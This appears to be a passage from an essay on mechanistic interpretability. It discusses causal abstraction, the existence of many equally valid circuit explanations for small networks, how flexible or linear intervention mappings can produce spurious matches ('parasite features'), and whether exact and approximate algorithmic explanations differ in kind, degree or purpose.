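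Beckers and colleagues also proved a result about approximate abstractions. If an algorithm is an approximate abstraction of a network, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of network parts, and everything has finitely many possible values, then the algorithm is exact for a second network with the same parts but different equations. An approximate circuit that meets these conditions is therefore an exact circuit of some other network. The theorem does not limit how much that network differs from the original, so one would need to find that out separately. For the clock formula, the second network could be much like the trained one without its noise. For the recipe of discarding the repeated name, it would be a version of GPT-2 small that ignores objects and makes few of the real model's mistakes.

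### Many algorithms for one network

More than one algorithm may pass every such test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute it as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These algorithms produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

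The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of it that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, the neurons in each part could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five.

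XOR may be an unusually easy case for rival explanations. It has only four possible inputs, so apart from noise each neuron takes at most four values, and many labels fit them. An explanation of the addition network has to fit 12,769 inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained their network on several logic gates at once, the number of interpretations also fell, at least up to four gates. But richer inputs do not remove the problem. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. In the clock and pizza dispute, researchers agreed about the logits of an addition network but disagreed about the steps before them.

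Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by re-encoding a layer's activity with a reversible mapping, swapping some of the new coordinates between two inputs, and decoding the result. They train the mapping so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five assumptions, this procedure can match any algorithm to any network if the mapping can be any reversible function.

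1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activity in a layer identifies the input, an unrestricted mapping can in effect look up what the algorithm would output after a swap. If each output can be produced by some pattern of activity, the mapping can then select a pattern that produces the output it looked up. The mapping therefore contains the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than a record of the input.

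Sutter and colleagues tried this on the sentence task with Pythia models. Their algorithm computes one intermediate variable, whether the giver is the first or second name, then outputs the other name. With a sufficiently flexible mapping, the swaps worked almost perfectly even in models with random weights. They also worked in small trained models that cannot do the task.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed. Linear mappings, which only rotate the coordinates, were far less permissive. In the largest model, their score approached perfect only late in training, roughly tracking the model's own accuracy. Geiger and colleagues likewise tie the choice of acceptable mappings to generalization and prediction.

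Another reply is to measure how complex the mapping is, as Dennett's test suggests. A mapping with thousands of fitted numbers can contain a whole algorithm, whereas a fixed translation has little room for one. For example, Nguyen reordered the numbers in multiplication modulo 113. The 112 nonzero numbers have 112! possible orders, and somebody free to choose among them could make many disorderly networks look orderly. Nguyen, however, ordered them as powers of 3. Only 48 numbers, including 3, could serve as the base, and they all produce the same waves with the frequencies renamed, so the choice of base cannot create the pattern. Sutter and colleagues warn, though, that in an older debate about decoding information from networks, researchers never agreed on how to trade accuracy against complexity.

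*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that requiring a linear mapping does not solve the problem either. Suppose a model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", but no later part of the model uses this value. A second value determines the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". A sentence about a man then has the values (−3, −1), and a sentence about a woman has (3, −1).

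A linear mapping can re-encode each pair as a sum and a difference. The sum is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman, and the difference (second value minus first) is 2 for the man. Inserting the woman's sum into the man's sentence and decoding gives (0, 2). The second value has changed from −1 to 2, so the model now writes "are". The swap makes it look as if gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender for this. The paper calls such combinations parasite features and reports finding them with linear mappings in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

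Passing an intervention test is thus necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. The risk that a wrong explanation passes is lower for these two circuits than for most, because neither depends on a trained mapping. Wang and colleagues swapped the whole output of heads, and Nanda and colleagues used waves from a standard mathematical decomposition. The weights also support both explanations, through the addition network's readout matrix and the match between the S-inhibition heads and a name mover. This support, which a parasite feature would lack, is evidence that the networks use these signals in normal operation, but it does not rule out every rival explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even for a given algorithm, the translation from the network is not unique.

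Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. If one explanation lets people predict and control the network, a second that does so equally well may be harmless. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for leaving a part out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more part.

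### A difference of kind, of degree or of purpose

The best argument for a difference in kind is that the addition network has a safe margin on every input and the sentence circuit does not, however good its average fit. A computer chip's voltages vary slightly, but its arithmetic is exact because its circuits treat everything above one threshold as 1 and everything below another as 0. An addition network can tolerate errors in the same way. If every logit deviates from the formula by less than half the gap between the right answer and its closest rival, the right answer always has the highest logit. In the sentence task, the gap between the names shrinks to zero and reverses on some sentences, so no error is small enough to be harmless on all of them.

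*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) offers another version of this view, based on how the network gets its answers. It reserves the term "principled understanding" for a model that stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. The addition network seems to reach this point during training. But the paper also stresses that compact circuits can operate alongside cruder mechanisms, so having a principle does not guarantee exact answers. Exact answers don't require an exact principle either, since networks that use the pizza algorithm get every sum right even though the algorithm relies on an approximation.

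Both α and the share of matching swaps support the view that exact and approximate algorithms differ only in degree, since exactness is the end of each scale. The algorithm need not change in kind when the network stops making mistakes. But "more exact" has no single meaning, because there are several scales. An explanation can have a low average error and a high worst-case error, or predict answers well and the effects of ablations poorly.

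Some conclude from this that exactness depends on the purpose of the explanation. The clock formula is good enough to predict every sum, but not to predict what happens if somebody holds the attention heads fixed. Being useful for something is not enough to meet this standard. A parasite feature lets people change the verb, but only through an artificial swap, so it fails as an account of what the model normally does. Once somebody has specified which inputs, changes and size of error matter, whether the explanation is good enough depends on the network and is not a matter of taste.

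The three views differ most clearly on the addition network just before cleanup. On the margin view, the clock formula was not yet an exact account of the network's answers, and became one only when the last mistake disappeared. On the view that exactness is a matter of degree, the formula had been improving as an account for thousands of passes through the training data. On the third view, it may already have been good enough for someone who only wanted to know which frequencies the finished network would use.
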